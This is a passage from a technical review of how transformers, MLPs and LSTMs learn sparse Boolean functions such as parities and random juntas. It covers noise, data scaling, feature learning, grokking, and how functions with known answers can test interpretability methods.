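Peters and colleagues tested transformers on 3,200 random juntas with n = 10, k between 5 and 7, 5,000 examples, and flip rates up to 30%. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, with little overfitting, but usually failed on clean ones. They succeeded only when the best rule for noisy inputs was close to the target. At flip rates below about 10%, this rule and the target were usually identical, so the failures occurred under fairly heavy noise.

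The best rule also tends to be simpler. For random functions of many bits, the paper gives its average sensitivity as roughly

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ),

which is 0.43n at p = 0.1 and 0.24n at p = 0.3, compared with 0.5n for the target. This is an average, and the paper includes a counterexample on six bits.

These failures don't yet show that a preference for simple functions does any harm. If another rule is more accurate on the training distribution, any learner that minimizes error should choose it. The data still contain enough information to recover the target. If a network gave the exact probability of each label, one could recover the target by dividing each Fourier coefficient by the matching power of 1 − 2p, but accuracy measures only the rounded answer.

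To isolate the effect of simplicity, Peters and colleagues looked for a target that is almost as accurate on noisy inputs as a simpler rule. They chose a function of eight bits that returns 1 when exactly three or four of them are 1, with p = 0.2. Direct calculation shows that the best rule for noisy inputs also returns 1 when two bits are 1. This rule is right on 62.4% of noisy examples, compared with 62.0% for the target, and its sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5. Transformers moved towards the simpler rule. They could learn the target when the loss included a term that rewards sensitive functions, but only if that term had about the right weight.

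This is decent evidence that the preference can determine the choice between two nearly equal rules. The fix didn't work for the majority function on four of 30 bits at p = 0.32, where the simpler rule is far more accurate. LSTMs also failed on the eight-bit target, in their case because they memorized the training data.

### A theorem about randomly chosen transformers

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the preference in the transformer architecture. Attention averages over all positions, so flipping one of n bits changes the final vector by only about 1/n. A transformer can magnify this change through layer normalization, which divides a vector by its spread. Strong magnification requires a spread close to zero, which only a tiny share of possible weights produces.

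The paper uses this to prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has inputs of zero sensitivity once n is large enough, meaning inputs where no single flip changes the output. Such a transformer with width D and L layers has at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) of these inputs. The full parity, sparse parities and the function FIRST, which returns the first bit, have none. The paper calls these functions provably unlearnable for long enough inputs.

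However, trained transformers learn some of these functions. Kövér and colleagues report that theirs learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths, and Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned single-bit functions with up to 700 input bits, despite noisy labels. The explanation is that the theorem applies only when n is large enough. For two layers of width 128, the formula gives more zero-sensitivity inputs than there are inputs in total until n reaches about 200, so the bound can't apply before then. The actual threshold depends on the weights and may be much higher. The theorem also describes random weights, and the link to trained ones is an argument from other work on how initialization constrains training.

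The theorem divides random juntas in a way that has little to do with their difficulty. A row of the truth table has zero sensitivity if all k neighbouring rows share its output. In the three-bit example, this row is 101. Each row of a random table has zero sensitivity with probability 2^−k. Since there are 2^k rows, a table has one such row on average, and roughly 60% of tables have at least one. The theorem excludes the other 40% for long enough inputs. But the chance that all ten random juntas in the 2022 experiment had such a row is around 1%, so the transformers there almost certainly learned some functions from the excluded group.

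### More data and slower training

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with MLPs on parities of half the input bits (k = n/2). In the basic setup, both networks trained for 10,000 steps of 256 examples each, regardless of training set size.

The MLPs improved with more data, reliably learning parities with n = 16 from 8,000 examples and n = 22 from 80,000. The transformers did best with 8,000 examples, from which they also learned parities with n = 16, and got worse with more. They failed at n = 12 and above when every batch was freshly drawn.

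A second setup used 1.25 training steps per example in the training set, so each example appeared about 320 times. The table gives the transformers' mean accuracy in both setups, with one column for each training set size.

| Setup | Accuracy | 2,400 examples | 8,000 examples | 24,000 examples | 80,000 examples | 240,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 18, fixed steps | Training | 0.993 | 0.889 | 0.594 | 0.506 | – |
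| n = 18, fixed steps | Test | 0.537 | 0.757 | 0.549 | 0.501 | – |
| n = 18, scaled steps | Training | 0.817 | 0.867 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| n = 18, scaled steps | Test | 0.494 | 0.705 | 0.610 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| n = 22, scaled steps | Training | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.904 | 0.876 | 0.771 |
| n = 22, scaled steps | Test | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.702 |

In the fixed-step results, training accuracy shows that the transformer failed in two different ways. With 2,400 examples, it overfitted, fitting the training data but failing on new strings. With 80,000, it was at chance even on its training data, so it had not yet learned anything when training stopped. Paren therefore claims only that, with a fixed number of training steps, more data can slow the transformer's learning so much that it ends up less accurate.

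When the number of training steps was scaled with the size of the training set, larger sets again generally gave better test results, and the largest parity that transformers learned rose from n = 14 with 2,400 examples to n = 20 with 240,000. Paren argues that a slowdown remains, because at n = 22 training accuracy fell from 0.904 with 24,000 examples to 0.771 with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. But test accuracy rose from 0.597 to 0.702. Most of the training accuracy on the smaller set must have come from memorized labels, and the larger set has ten times as many labels to memorize. The drop in training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the parity became harder to learn.

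Each average also covers only five runs. Most of the intermediate test scores with scaled steps are close to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9, as they would be if each run either learned the parity completely or stayed at chance accuracy. In that case, 0.597 would correspond to one successful run and 0.702 to two. The two budgets are identical with 8,000 examples, yet the test scores at n = 18 were 0.757 and 0.705, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

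It is also unclear whether the number of different examples causes the slowdown. With n = 12 there are 4,096 possible inputs, so a training set of 80,000 contains all of them, about 20 times each. A long run of fresh batches also contains them all. Yet after 10,000 steps the transformer reached a test accuracy of 0.975 when trained on the fixed set and 0.499 when trained on fresh batches. A fixed training set has small accidental imbalances that stay the same in every pass, while in fresh data they average out. Since biased inputs make parities easier to detect, these imbalances might give the transformer a steady signal. Paren cites work by Jingwen Liu and colleagues that traces similar speed-ups partly to such sampling biases, but did not measure the gradients in these runs.

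### Differences other than architecture

Paren warns against reading the study as a head-to-head evaluation. At the same width setting, the transformer has about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It also trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 0.0003 for the MLP. The transformer used weight decay, gradient clipping and dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, while the MLP used none of them.

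Parameter count probably doesn't explain the MLP's lead on fresh data, since the smallest MLP, with about 2,000 parameters, learned parities up to n = 18, while a transformer with 40,000 did poorly at n = 8. The learning rate doesn't explain why transformers first improved and then got worse with more data, since the pattern persisted when Paren raised their rate to 0.0003.

Regularization is a more serious problem for the results on noise. When between 10% and 40% of the examples contradicted the parity, MLPs often overfitted and transformers did better. But only the transformers had dropout and weight decay, which discourage overfitting. Without a regularized MLP or an unregularized transformer to compare, we can't tell how much of this robustness comes from the architecture. The study adds noise by flipping one relevant input bit, which for a parity is the same as flipping the label. Its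 results therefore provide no evidence about the failures that Peters and colleagues found on random juntas.

### How the ranking changes

The ranking of the architectures depends on the task, even within a single study. In the last two rows of the table, the input contains five separate parities, of 4 to 12 bits. The 4-bit parity matches the label on 60% of examples and the 12-bit parity on all of them, so the shorter, easier parities act as shortcuts.

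| Target | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 30,000 examples, clean | LSTM ahead of transformer |
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits | 30,000 examples, clean | Transformer ahead of LSTM |
| Majority of 5 of 40 bits | 2,000 examples, modest input noise | Transformer ahead of LSTM |
| Majority of 4 of 30 bits | 32% of input bits flipped | Nearly equal |
| Parity of 11 of 22 bits | 80,000 examples, 10,000 steps | MLP ahead of transformer |
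| Five parities | 8,000 examples, scaled steps | Small transformer ahead of all MLPs, at about 78% |
| Five parities | Larger training sets, scaled steps | MLP ahead of transformer |

A general claim that one architecture learns sparse functions better than another would have to hold across different targets and experimental conditions. The targets would need to include random juntas as well as parities, because noisy inputs and noisy labels pose the same problem when the targets are all parities. Each architecture would need the same amount of tuning, including regularization, and the comparison would have to be repeated at equal parameter counts and at equal computing time. Training would have to continue until the results stop changing, and the report would need to include training accuracy and the number of successful runs alongside the mean.

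None of the four studies comes close to this. None trained an MLP and a transformer on the same random juntas, so their results don't show which of the two needs fewer examples, even for the basic recipe with clean labels.

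## Looking for feature learning inside trained networks

The experiments so far scored the outputs of trained networks. High accuracy on a random junta shows that a network uses the relevant bits, but a method with fixed features could use them too, given enough examples. Feature learning means that training changed the network's internal representation so that the relevant directions stand out. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) adopts a minimal standard for this, "weak recovery", which requires only that the learned directions overlap with the true ones by clearly more than chance. Possible evidence includes a comparison with fixed kernels, the first-layer weights, and changes in the kernel the network defines.

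### Beating a fixed kernel

A kernel method can't change its features, so if a network learns something no fixed kernel can, it must have changed its features. This argument is strong for parity. By the counting argument from the section on kernels, a fixed kernel with 1,000 examples explains on average at most about 10% of the variance of a three-bit parity with n = 40, because there are 9,880 possible sets of three bits. A network that fits such parities closely from 1,000 examples has almost certainly learned features.

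Barak and colleagues show that a kernel with D features of bounded size, combined with weights of total norm at most R, fails on at least one parity if D·R² is well below the number of possible k-bit sets. For n = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 sets, while an MLP with ten hidden units has only 320 parameters, so a kernel with one feature per parameter would need large weights to fit every parity. With 1,000 hidden units and n = 40, the network has 42,000 parameters, more than the number of three-bit sets, so the limit is no longer useful.

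Comparing a network with a kernel is less informative on a random junta. For k = 3, terms of at most two bits make up an average of 7/8 of the squared coefficients, and a standard kernel can learn those terms from a moderate number of examples. If the network does better, the experimenter may have picked a poor kernel. A fairer baseline is the same network with its first layer frozen at the starting weights. If the fully trained network beats this baseline, changes in the first layer helped, but the result doesn't show what those changes were.

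### Weight on the relevant bits

Juntas allow a more direct measurement, because the experimenter knows the support. Write w_ji for the weight from input bit i to hidden unit j. A simple measure of support recovery is

share = (sum of w_ji² over all units and the relevant bits) / (sum of w_ji² over all units and all bits).

Before training, the expected share is k/n, which is 7.5% for three bits out of 40 and 53% for eight out of 15. A share of 60% after training would therefore be good evidence of feature learning in the first case but almost none in the second.

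The share measures which bits the first layer uses, but the later layers can still combine them wrongly. In the three-bit example from the first section, a network could put all its first-layer weight on a, b and c and still compute the wrong function of them.

| Function the network computes | Share | Accuracy on the example |
|---|---|---|
| The example itself | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of a, b and c | 100% | 87.5% |
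| Majority of a, b and c | 100% | 37.5% |
| The example with every output reversed | 100% | 0% |

Reversing the sign of the output layer moves a network from the first row to the last. In practice, missing data is a more likely cause of errors, because even a network with a share of 100% can't beat the known-support ceiling on average.

*Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a random function of many bits usually shares all its low-order Fourier coefficients with a different Boolean function. The coefficients typically don't determine the function until they include sets of almost half the bits. A network could therefore match every single-bit and two-bit correlation of a large random truth table and still compute the wrong function.

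The share can also be misleadingly low. For example, a network with n = 40 and k = 3 might have 1,000 hidden units, six of which compute the target perfectly from the three relevant bits. Each of the six has squared incoming weights summing to 10. The other 994 each have squared incoming weights summing to 1, spread evenly over all the bits, but their output weights are zero. The share is then 13%, even though the network's output doesn't depend on any irrelevant bit. Multiplying each unit's squared incoming weights by its squared output weight raises the share to 100%. This weighted share also stays the same when a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its output weight is halved, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

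Neither version works for a standard transformer, because it applies the same weights at every position and so has no separate first-layer weights for each bit. An experimenter would instead have to measure how strongly flipping each bit changes the transformer's internal vectors.

### Changes in the network's own kernel

At each moment of training, a network defines a kernel called the neural tangent kernel. It measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of the output's gradients at those inputs, taken with respect to all weights. If the kernel hardly changes during training, the network behaves like a kernel method with fixed features, and researchers call the training "lazy".

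A large change in the kernel rules out lazy training, but a network that memorizes random labels can change its kernel too. Because the relevant bits of a junta are known, the experimenter can also check the direction of the change. Before training, flipping a relevant bit should affect similarity about as much as flipping an irrelevant one, averaged over random starting weights. After training, flipping an irrelevant bit should have almost no effect on similarity if the network has learned the right features.

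*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) trained two input-reweighting kernel methods on sparse parities, and both learned feature matrices concentrated on the support. With 25,000 examples of a four-bit parity with n = 50, one method's accuracy also jumped suddenly, as often happens in neural networks. Such jumps therefore do not require layered networks or gradient descent on their weights.

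### Progress during the plateau

The best-known evidence of feature learning on sparse parity comes from Barak and colleagues, who in 2022 trained 15 types of network on parities with n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4, drawing new examples for every batch. The networks included two-layer MLPs with 10 to 1,000 ReLU units and even single units with unusual activation functions. With a suitable learning rate, every type reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, for every combination of n, k, loss function and initial weight distribution. Transformers and the narrowest MLPs needed batches of at least 16 examples, while the others needed only one example per step.

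For most networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that gradient descent was not just searching at random for the right set of bits during this time. In a million runs, a random search with no memory would succeed within the first hundredth of the median time about 7,000 times (0.7%), but no run succeeded that early. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on the choice of training examples. Very wide networks learned only a little faster, although the extra width would give a random search many more chances at once.

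Their alternative explanation is the Fourier gap. Suppose a ReLU unit starts with equal weights on all bits, and the loss rewards agreement between its output and the label. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1. Up to sign, the gradient for its weight on bit i is the average of the label times x_i over all inputs, with inputs on which the unit is inactive counted as zero.

1. If i is relevant, x_i appears twice in the product and cancels. What remains is a parity of k − 1 bits.
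2. If i is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits.
3. Whether the unit is active is a majority vote, and a majority vote correlates less with larger parities. For even k, the gradient on a relevant bit is therefore larger.

With n = 41 and k = 4, the exact values are 0.0016 for a relevant bit and 0.00013 for an irrelevant one. In a batch of 32 examples, the sampling noise is about 0.125, nearly 80 times the larger value. The noise hides the signal in any single step, but the signal adds up faster over many steps because it always points in the same direction. If the gradient stayed at its starting value, the accumulated signal would match the accumulated noise after about 6,000 steps.

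Barak and colleagues explain the sudden end of the plateau with an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of bits. If each group contains one relevant bit and all weights start equal, the gradient on a relevant weight is the product of the k − 1 other relevant weights, so these weights grow faster as they get larger. For k = 4, a relevant weight w grows at a rate of w³. At that rate it would become infinite in finite time, and 99% of that time would pass before it reached ten times its starting value. Meanwhile, the many irrelevant weights still dominate the output. Barak and colleagues prove that, for large n, such a network has an error of at least 49% for almost all the time before it succeeds.

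Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights of ordinary networks had moved from their starting values. This distance grew gradually during the plateau, while loss and accuracy were flat. Weights also move when there is nothing to learn, but the growth looked different when the network trained on noise. Barak and colleagues also measured the Fourier gap directly during training and found that it tended to increase.

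The explanation has gaps. The convergence theorem for MLPs requires starting weights of +1 and −1, very large batches and an even k. For odd k, the calculation above gives zero for every bit, yet the trained networks also learned three-bit parities. In wide networks whose units raise their weighted sum to the k-th power, the error began to fall immediately, without a plateau, perhaps because each unit already contains a term for every product of k bits. Whether a plateau appears therefore depends on both the target and the network.

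Because networks can make hidden progress, a run that looks like a failure may not be one. Paren's transformers were sometimes still at chance on their training data after 10,000 steps. We can't tell from accuracy whether such a network has made no progress or is close to the end of its plateau, but an internal measure might distinguish the two.

### Delayed generalization and sparse subnetworks

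A network trained on a fixed set of examples can also fit them first and learn the rule much later. Researchers call this delayed generalization, or grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied it on three-bit parity with n = 40 and 1,000 examples. They trained an MLP with 1,000 ReLU units five times, using weight decay.

To find the part of the network that determines its predictions, they ranked the units by the size of their incoming weights and removed the smallest ones as long as no prediction changed. This "active subnetwork" was large while the network was only fitting the training data. When test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%, the subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude, to six units in three runs and eight in two. The incoming weights of these units had been about as large as those of the rest until shortly before the jump, then grew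 rapidly while most others decayed. At the same time, the small subnetwork's predictions came to match the full network's. The pattern also appeared with weaker weight decay and with four-bit parity.

Merrill and colleagues describe the transition as competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. This may be the same process that Barak and colleagues saw. Self-reinforcing growth looks sudden in a plot of size, even if it is steady early on. A unit can also turn towards the relevant bits without growing, and its size would not show this. Plotting the share for the units that survive would help settle whether the two processes are the same.

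The small subnetwork's algorithm is less certain. A ReLU network can calculate three-bit parity with eight units, one for each row of the truth table, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a variant with six. They speculate that the trained networks use one of these designs. A third design works from the sum of the three bits and needs only four units, but the trained networks don't appear to use it. A matching number of units is weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm. Checking which of the eight rows activate each surviving unit would be a better test and would take almost no computation.

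Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, repeated this task with the same numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units, running each configuration 20 times. The ordinary network took an average of 70 passes over the data to reach 100% training accuracy and 137 to reach 100% test accuracy. Adding seven mechanisms reduced these averages to 16 and 18 passes.

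Two of the mechanisms account for most of the gain. A connection mask keeps only the largest 35% of first-layer weights and updates the selection every ten passes. Homeostasis raises the activation threshold of units that are active too often and lowers it for units that are active too rarely. With both, test accuracy reached 100% after 22 passes, compared with 43 for the mask alone and 69 for homeostasis alone.

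Merrill and colleagues only observed that sparsity and generalization appear together. Leon forced the connections to be sparse and the network generalized sooner, which is better evidence that sparsity helps on this task. But the size of the final subnetwork doesn't explain the speedup.

| Mechanisms switched on | Passes to 100% test accuracy | Units in the final active subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
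| All except inhibition and decorrelation | 17 | 7 |
| All except gain modulation and homeostasis | 36 | 24 |
| Gain modulation and homeostasis only | 66 | 7 |

Here gain modulation scales each unit's response depending on the input, inhibition makes units suppress one another, and decorrelation penalizes units with similar activity. The slowest of these three configurations ended with as small a subnetwork as the fastest. The averages include only runs that reached 100%. With the Adam optimizer, Leon's results were generally worse, and the networks sometimes did not generalize in the time available.

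Leon also calculated more than a dozen internal statistics, including the fraction of inactive units and the similarity of units' activity. They show that the successful networks were sparse, but because none of them uses the known support, we can't tell how much of the networks' weight was on the three relevant bits.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides a counterexample to the idea that generalization requires a sparse subnetwork. It trained networks on three-bit parity with n = 20 and about 2,000 examples, using either a reference learning rule or one that spreads the computation more evenly across the network. The even rule raised participation, a measure of how much of the network takes part in the computation, from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy was 100% under both rules. With about 300 examples, participation rose from 0.08 to 0.89 and accuracy fell only to 98.8%. These networks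 generalized without delay, and each result covers three runs, so the experiment doesn't contradict what Merrill and colleagues saw. But counting active units is a poor test for feature learning, because a junta target implies sparsity over inputs, not over units.

Weight decay may not be essential to the delay either. According to Leon's review, Kumar and colleagues argued in 2024 that delayed generalization is a late switch from lazy training to feature learning. In their account, the delay occurs when the network's initial kernel suits the target poorly and there are enough examples to learn the features eventually but too few for the first fit to generalize. They produced the delay with plain gradient descent without weight decay. If they are right, the kernel should change most around the time test accuracy rises, which an experimenter could check on a junta.

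### When learning features makes a network worse

On parity, learning features is the only practical way to succeed from few examples. On other targets, however, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* that networks that learn features can do worse than networks that don't.

One study compared two ways of training two-layer ReLU networks on points from a sphere. In the lazy regime, the network acts as a fixed kernel. In the feature-learning regime, its units end up pointing in at most about as many directions as there are training examples. Each direction puts a kink in the network's output. If the target is smooth, these kinks add error, and the lazy network does better because its many units produce a smoother function.

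In five dimensions, their theory predicts that the squared error on a smooth target falls like T^(−2.5) for lazy training and T^(−1.75) for feature learning. Ten times as many examples would reduce the error by a factor of about 316 with lazy training and 56 with feature learning. The derivation isn't fully rigorous, but simulations with up to five dimensions agreed with it, even when the target was the constant 1. Fully connected networks also classified images from three standard data sets more accurately in the lazy regime. Petrini and colleagues found that the lazy networks reacted less to small deformations of an image, which rarely change what it shows. They think this smoothness plausibly explains the difference in accuracy. Feature learning does help modern image networks, however, and Petrini and colleagues don't settle why.

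A network that performs worse than a kernel may therefore still have learned features. The result also exposes a bias in juntas as test tasks, because every junta favors methods that select inputs. A network can ignore an irrelevant bit by setting the weights on that bit to zero, so selecting a few directions does no harm on a junta. Setting weights to zero in this way can't make the output insensitive to rotations or deformations, so experiments on juntas alone can't reveal when selection does harm.

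### Why parity and random juntas give different curves

The evidence from Barak, Merrill, Leon and their colleagues all comes from parity, and random juntas will probably produce different curves. A parity gives the first gradient only the small Fourier-gap signal, while a random junta usually provides single-bit correlations as well. The table compares the two for the same ReLU unit, with equal starting weights and n = 41. It gives the number of examples at which the first gradient on a relevant bit matches its sampling noise. The values are calculated, and for the random junta they count only the single-bit term at its typical size.

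| k | Random truth table | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | about 190,000 |
| 6 | 128 | about 29 million |
| 10 | 2,048 | about 32 billion |

One batch of 32 examples is enough to detect a typical relevant bit of a random four-bit table. The network can start shifting weight to the relevant bits immediately, and its accuracy can rise as it does. Training may therefore never show a plateau, and the lack of one is not evidence against feature learning. Some random juntas will still cause a delay, because about 20% of single-bit coefficients at k = 4 are exactly zero.

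Parity is the better target for testing whether internal progress comes before visible progress, because the two are far apart in time. A random junta is better for testing whether a network that has found the relevant bits also learns the correct truth table, because with parity almost nothing is left to learn once the network has found those bits.

Recent experiments have mostly looked at one kind of target at a time. Leon and *Grokking Can Be Steered* looked inside networks trained on parity, while Ghoukasian and Kratsios trained networks on random juntas but measured their accuracy and running time. For a direct comparison, one could train the same network on both targets with the same n, k and T, and record the share, the kernel and the accuracy throughout, along with the accuracy of a copy with a frozen first layer. If the Fourier-gap explanation is right, the share should rise well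 before accuracy does on parity, but at about the same time as accuracy on most random juntas.

Such an experiment should also include functions between these extremes. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) points out that uniformly drawn truth tables mostly give functions without any structure, so it grouped functions by their sensitivity and the size of their largest Fourier term, and sampled from every group. This made little difference to the distribution of network performance for five-bit functions, so the grouping may only be worthwhile for larger k.

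## Testing interpretability methods on functions with known answers

The measurements in the previous section depended on knowing the junta's support. Researchers can use the same knowledge to test interpretability methods. They train a network on a junta, apply the method to the network, and compare the method's output with the junta. This comparison can check only the parts of the answer that the junta determines.

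### What the truth table fixes

A random junta fixes the relevant bits and the output for every input, but not the steps in between, as the two networks for the three-bit example in the first section showed. Even the XOR of two bits x and y has at least two natural formulas:

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)

A network could use either of these formulas, or it could add the two bits and respond only when the sum is 1, which matches neither.

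Most larger random tables don't even have a short formula, which also limited MACCHIATO's certificate. Counting the possible circuits of two-input gates shows how many gates most tables need at least. With eight input bits, the first gate can take any of 28 pairs and apply any of 16 two-bit functions, which gives 448 options. Each later gate can also use the outputs of earlier gates. Multiplying the options for 22 gates gives about 2^245 circuits, but there are 2^256 truth tables on eight bits, so at most one table in about 2,000 can have a circuit of 22 gates or fewer. The parity of eight bits needs only seven gates. For ten bits, the same calculation shows that nearly all tables need at least 75 gates, compared with nine for parity.

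The argument is weak for small tables. At k = 5 it rules out only circuits of three gates, which are already too small because connecting five bits takes four.

We learn little when a method that looks for short algorithms fails on a random eight-bit table. A random junta is a good test of whether a method finds the right inputs, but it can't test whether the method finds "the" algorithm.

### Recovering a junta with queries

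Finding the inputs and the table is easy for anyone who can run the network on chosen inputs. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studied how to replace a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves in the same way. One of his results covers networks that compute a k-junta exactly. It relies on earlier work on learning with queries, and a simple version of the procedure has four steps:

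1. Run the network on random inputs until two of them give different outputs.
2. In the first input, change half of the bits that differ so that they match the second input. The output for this mixed input must differ from one of the two original outputs. Keep that pair, which now differs in only about half as many bits, and repeat until the pair differs in a single bit. That bit is relevant.
3. Draw random pairs of inputs that agree on all the relevant bits found so far. If the outputs of a pair differ, another relevant bit must be responsible, and step 2 will find it.
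4. When many such pairs show no difference, run the network once for every setting of the bits found and write down the table.

Boix-Adserà's bound on the number of runs is of order k log n + 2^k log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The total time is polynomial in n and 2^k. With n = 40 and k = 8, each search takes at most six runs, so eight searches take at most 48, and the table takes 256. There are about 77 million ways to choose eight of the 40 bits.

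The random pairs add little for most random juntas. Even when only one relevant bit is missing, a pair in step 3 gives different outputs about a quarter of the time, so 30 pairs would miss the bit in about 0.02% of cases. An AND of eight bits is harder, because its output is 1 on only one input in 256.

Boix-Adserà argues that extracting a junta in this way is far cheaper than learning it from noisy examples in the first place.

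The procedure uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture. It reveals nothing about the mechanism, since two networks with the same outputs would give the same result. It is still a useful baseline for an interpretability method that examines thousands of weights and activations but identifies only the relevant bits, because a few hundred runs of the network could also identify them.

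The guarantee assumes that the network computes a k-junta exactly. A trained network with a few errors usually doesn't, so the search may correctly return an extra bit that affects the network's output on only a handful of inputs, even though the target function doesn't depend on that bit.

For decision trees, Boix-Adserà does use the network's internals, because extracting a tree from outputs alone is NP-hard in general. He assumes that for every path from the root, the AND of the tests along that path is a weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights of limited size. The algorithm uses regression to check which ANDs the activations represent this way, then assembles the tree, all in polynomial time when inputs are uniform. In experiments, it extracted trees from trained deep networks. This comes closer to the mechanism, but a successful regression shows only that an AND is available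 in the activations, and later layers may not use it.

### How many circuits explain one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internals can show which explanation is correct when its outputs can't. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR and searched for explanations in two directions.

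In the circuit-first search, they deleted part of the network and checked whether the rest still computed XOR. Whenever it did, they looked for ways to label the remaining units as logic gates consistent with their activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a formula for XOR and looked for units that could play the role of its intermediate steps. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, copied the activation of the chosen units into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicts. They accepted only perfect matches.

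The XOR network contained 85 working circuits with an average of about 536 gate labelings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas but found 159 perfect matches, with each formula matching in several places.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training to a much lower loss removed only a few of the matching algorithms, so incomplete training does not explain why there were multiple explanations. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

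The largest counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labelings. Two of them differ only in the output gate's response to a combination of internal values that never occurs. In others, two first-layer units swap labels, so the unit called NAND in one explanation is called NOR in another. Each unit's activation falls as the number of ones rises, so the unit looks like NAND with a low cut-off and NOR with a high one. A description such as "decreases with the sum of the two bits" would replace both labels. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from treating real-valued units as binary gates.

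That still leaves dozens of circuits made of different units and connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes this kind of ambiguity to overdetermination, where several pathways in the network are each sufficient to produce the behavior. Deleting everything outside one pathway then shows that the pathway is sufficient, but not that the intact network relies on it. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, such as the copying test described above, but even this test can leave many candidates, as the 159 matches show.

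Training a network on several tasks also helped a little. As the number of logic gates computed in parallel rose to four, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly, perhaps because fewer units were left over. Adding more gates produced no clear further change.

Researchers can't list all the circuits of a large network, but Méloux and colleagues studied a bigger one indirectly by counting the circuits in its last few layers. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three much narrower layers, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output, and any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. Because the network was deliberately narrow at the end, the example shows that the problem can occur with real images but not how common it is.

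For a junta benchmark, checking that the circuit reproduces the truth table is therefore too weak a criterion for success, because two methods could return different circuits and both get full marks.

### Easy features take up more of the representation

Interpretability methods can also miss a computation that the network performs perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer MLP on 32 input bits to produce two statistically independent outputs that were equally important to the task. The easy output copied one bit, and the hard output was the parity of four others. The remaining 27 bits were irrelevant. The network learned both outputs with 100% accuracy on new inputs.

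The researchers then examined the last hidden layer. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the layer's activations from the value of one output, and measured how much of the variation in the activations it explained:

share explained = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared size of the activations),

averaged over test inputs. Over ten training runs, the easy output explained far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and most rapidly while accuracy on the parity was improving. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, they saw two clusters that corresponded to the copied bit, with almost no trace of the parity.

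The activations also contained the parity, but along directions with less variation, so anyone who relied on such a plot would conclude that the network computes only one bit.

The network learns the easy output first, which could explain the gap. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the parity alone until it had learned it, and then added the easy output. The gap narrowed, but the easy output still explained more. The network might also represent the parity indirectly, through the individual patterns of its four bits, so they repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 patterns. A large gap remained when both outputs were trained simultaneously, but it disappeared when the parity was trained first. Both the order of learning and the greater number of ways to represent a parity therefore seem to contribute to the gap.

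In another experiment, rare features explained less of the variation than common features of the same difficulty. One easy and one hard feature had the value 1 in half of the examples, while another easy feature and another hard one had the value 1 in only 10%.

In a control test, a linear classifier could read the easy bit from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Being able to read a bit from a network's activations is therefore no evidence that training taught the network to use it.

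These results suggest that a method could fail on random juntas because a relevant bit with a large single-bit coefficient may leave a stronger trace in the activations than an equally influential bit that acts only in combination with others. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this, since each of their outputs was a separate function. They found that the biases can shrink or reverse with other architectures and optimizers, so one would have to check for this effect in the network being studied.

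### Reading a formula from the weights

The weights can also reveal a computation directly if the target has a suitable structure. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, start from a hand-built network that computes several ANDs at once. To compute x3 AND x6, they choose a set of hidden units, called the code, and give both bits a weight of 1 on each of these units. With a bias of −1, every unit in the code computes

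ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1),

which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Codes for different ANDs may share units. One unit then responds to several ANDs, but the network can still tell them apart as long as the codes overlap only a little.

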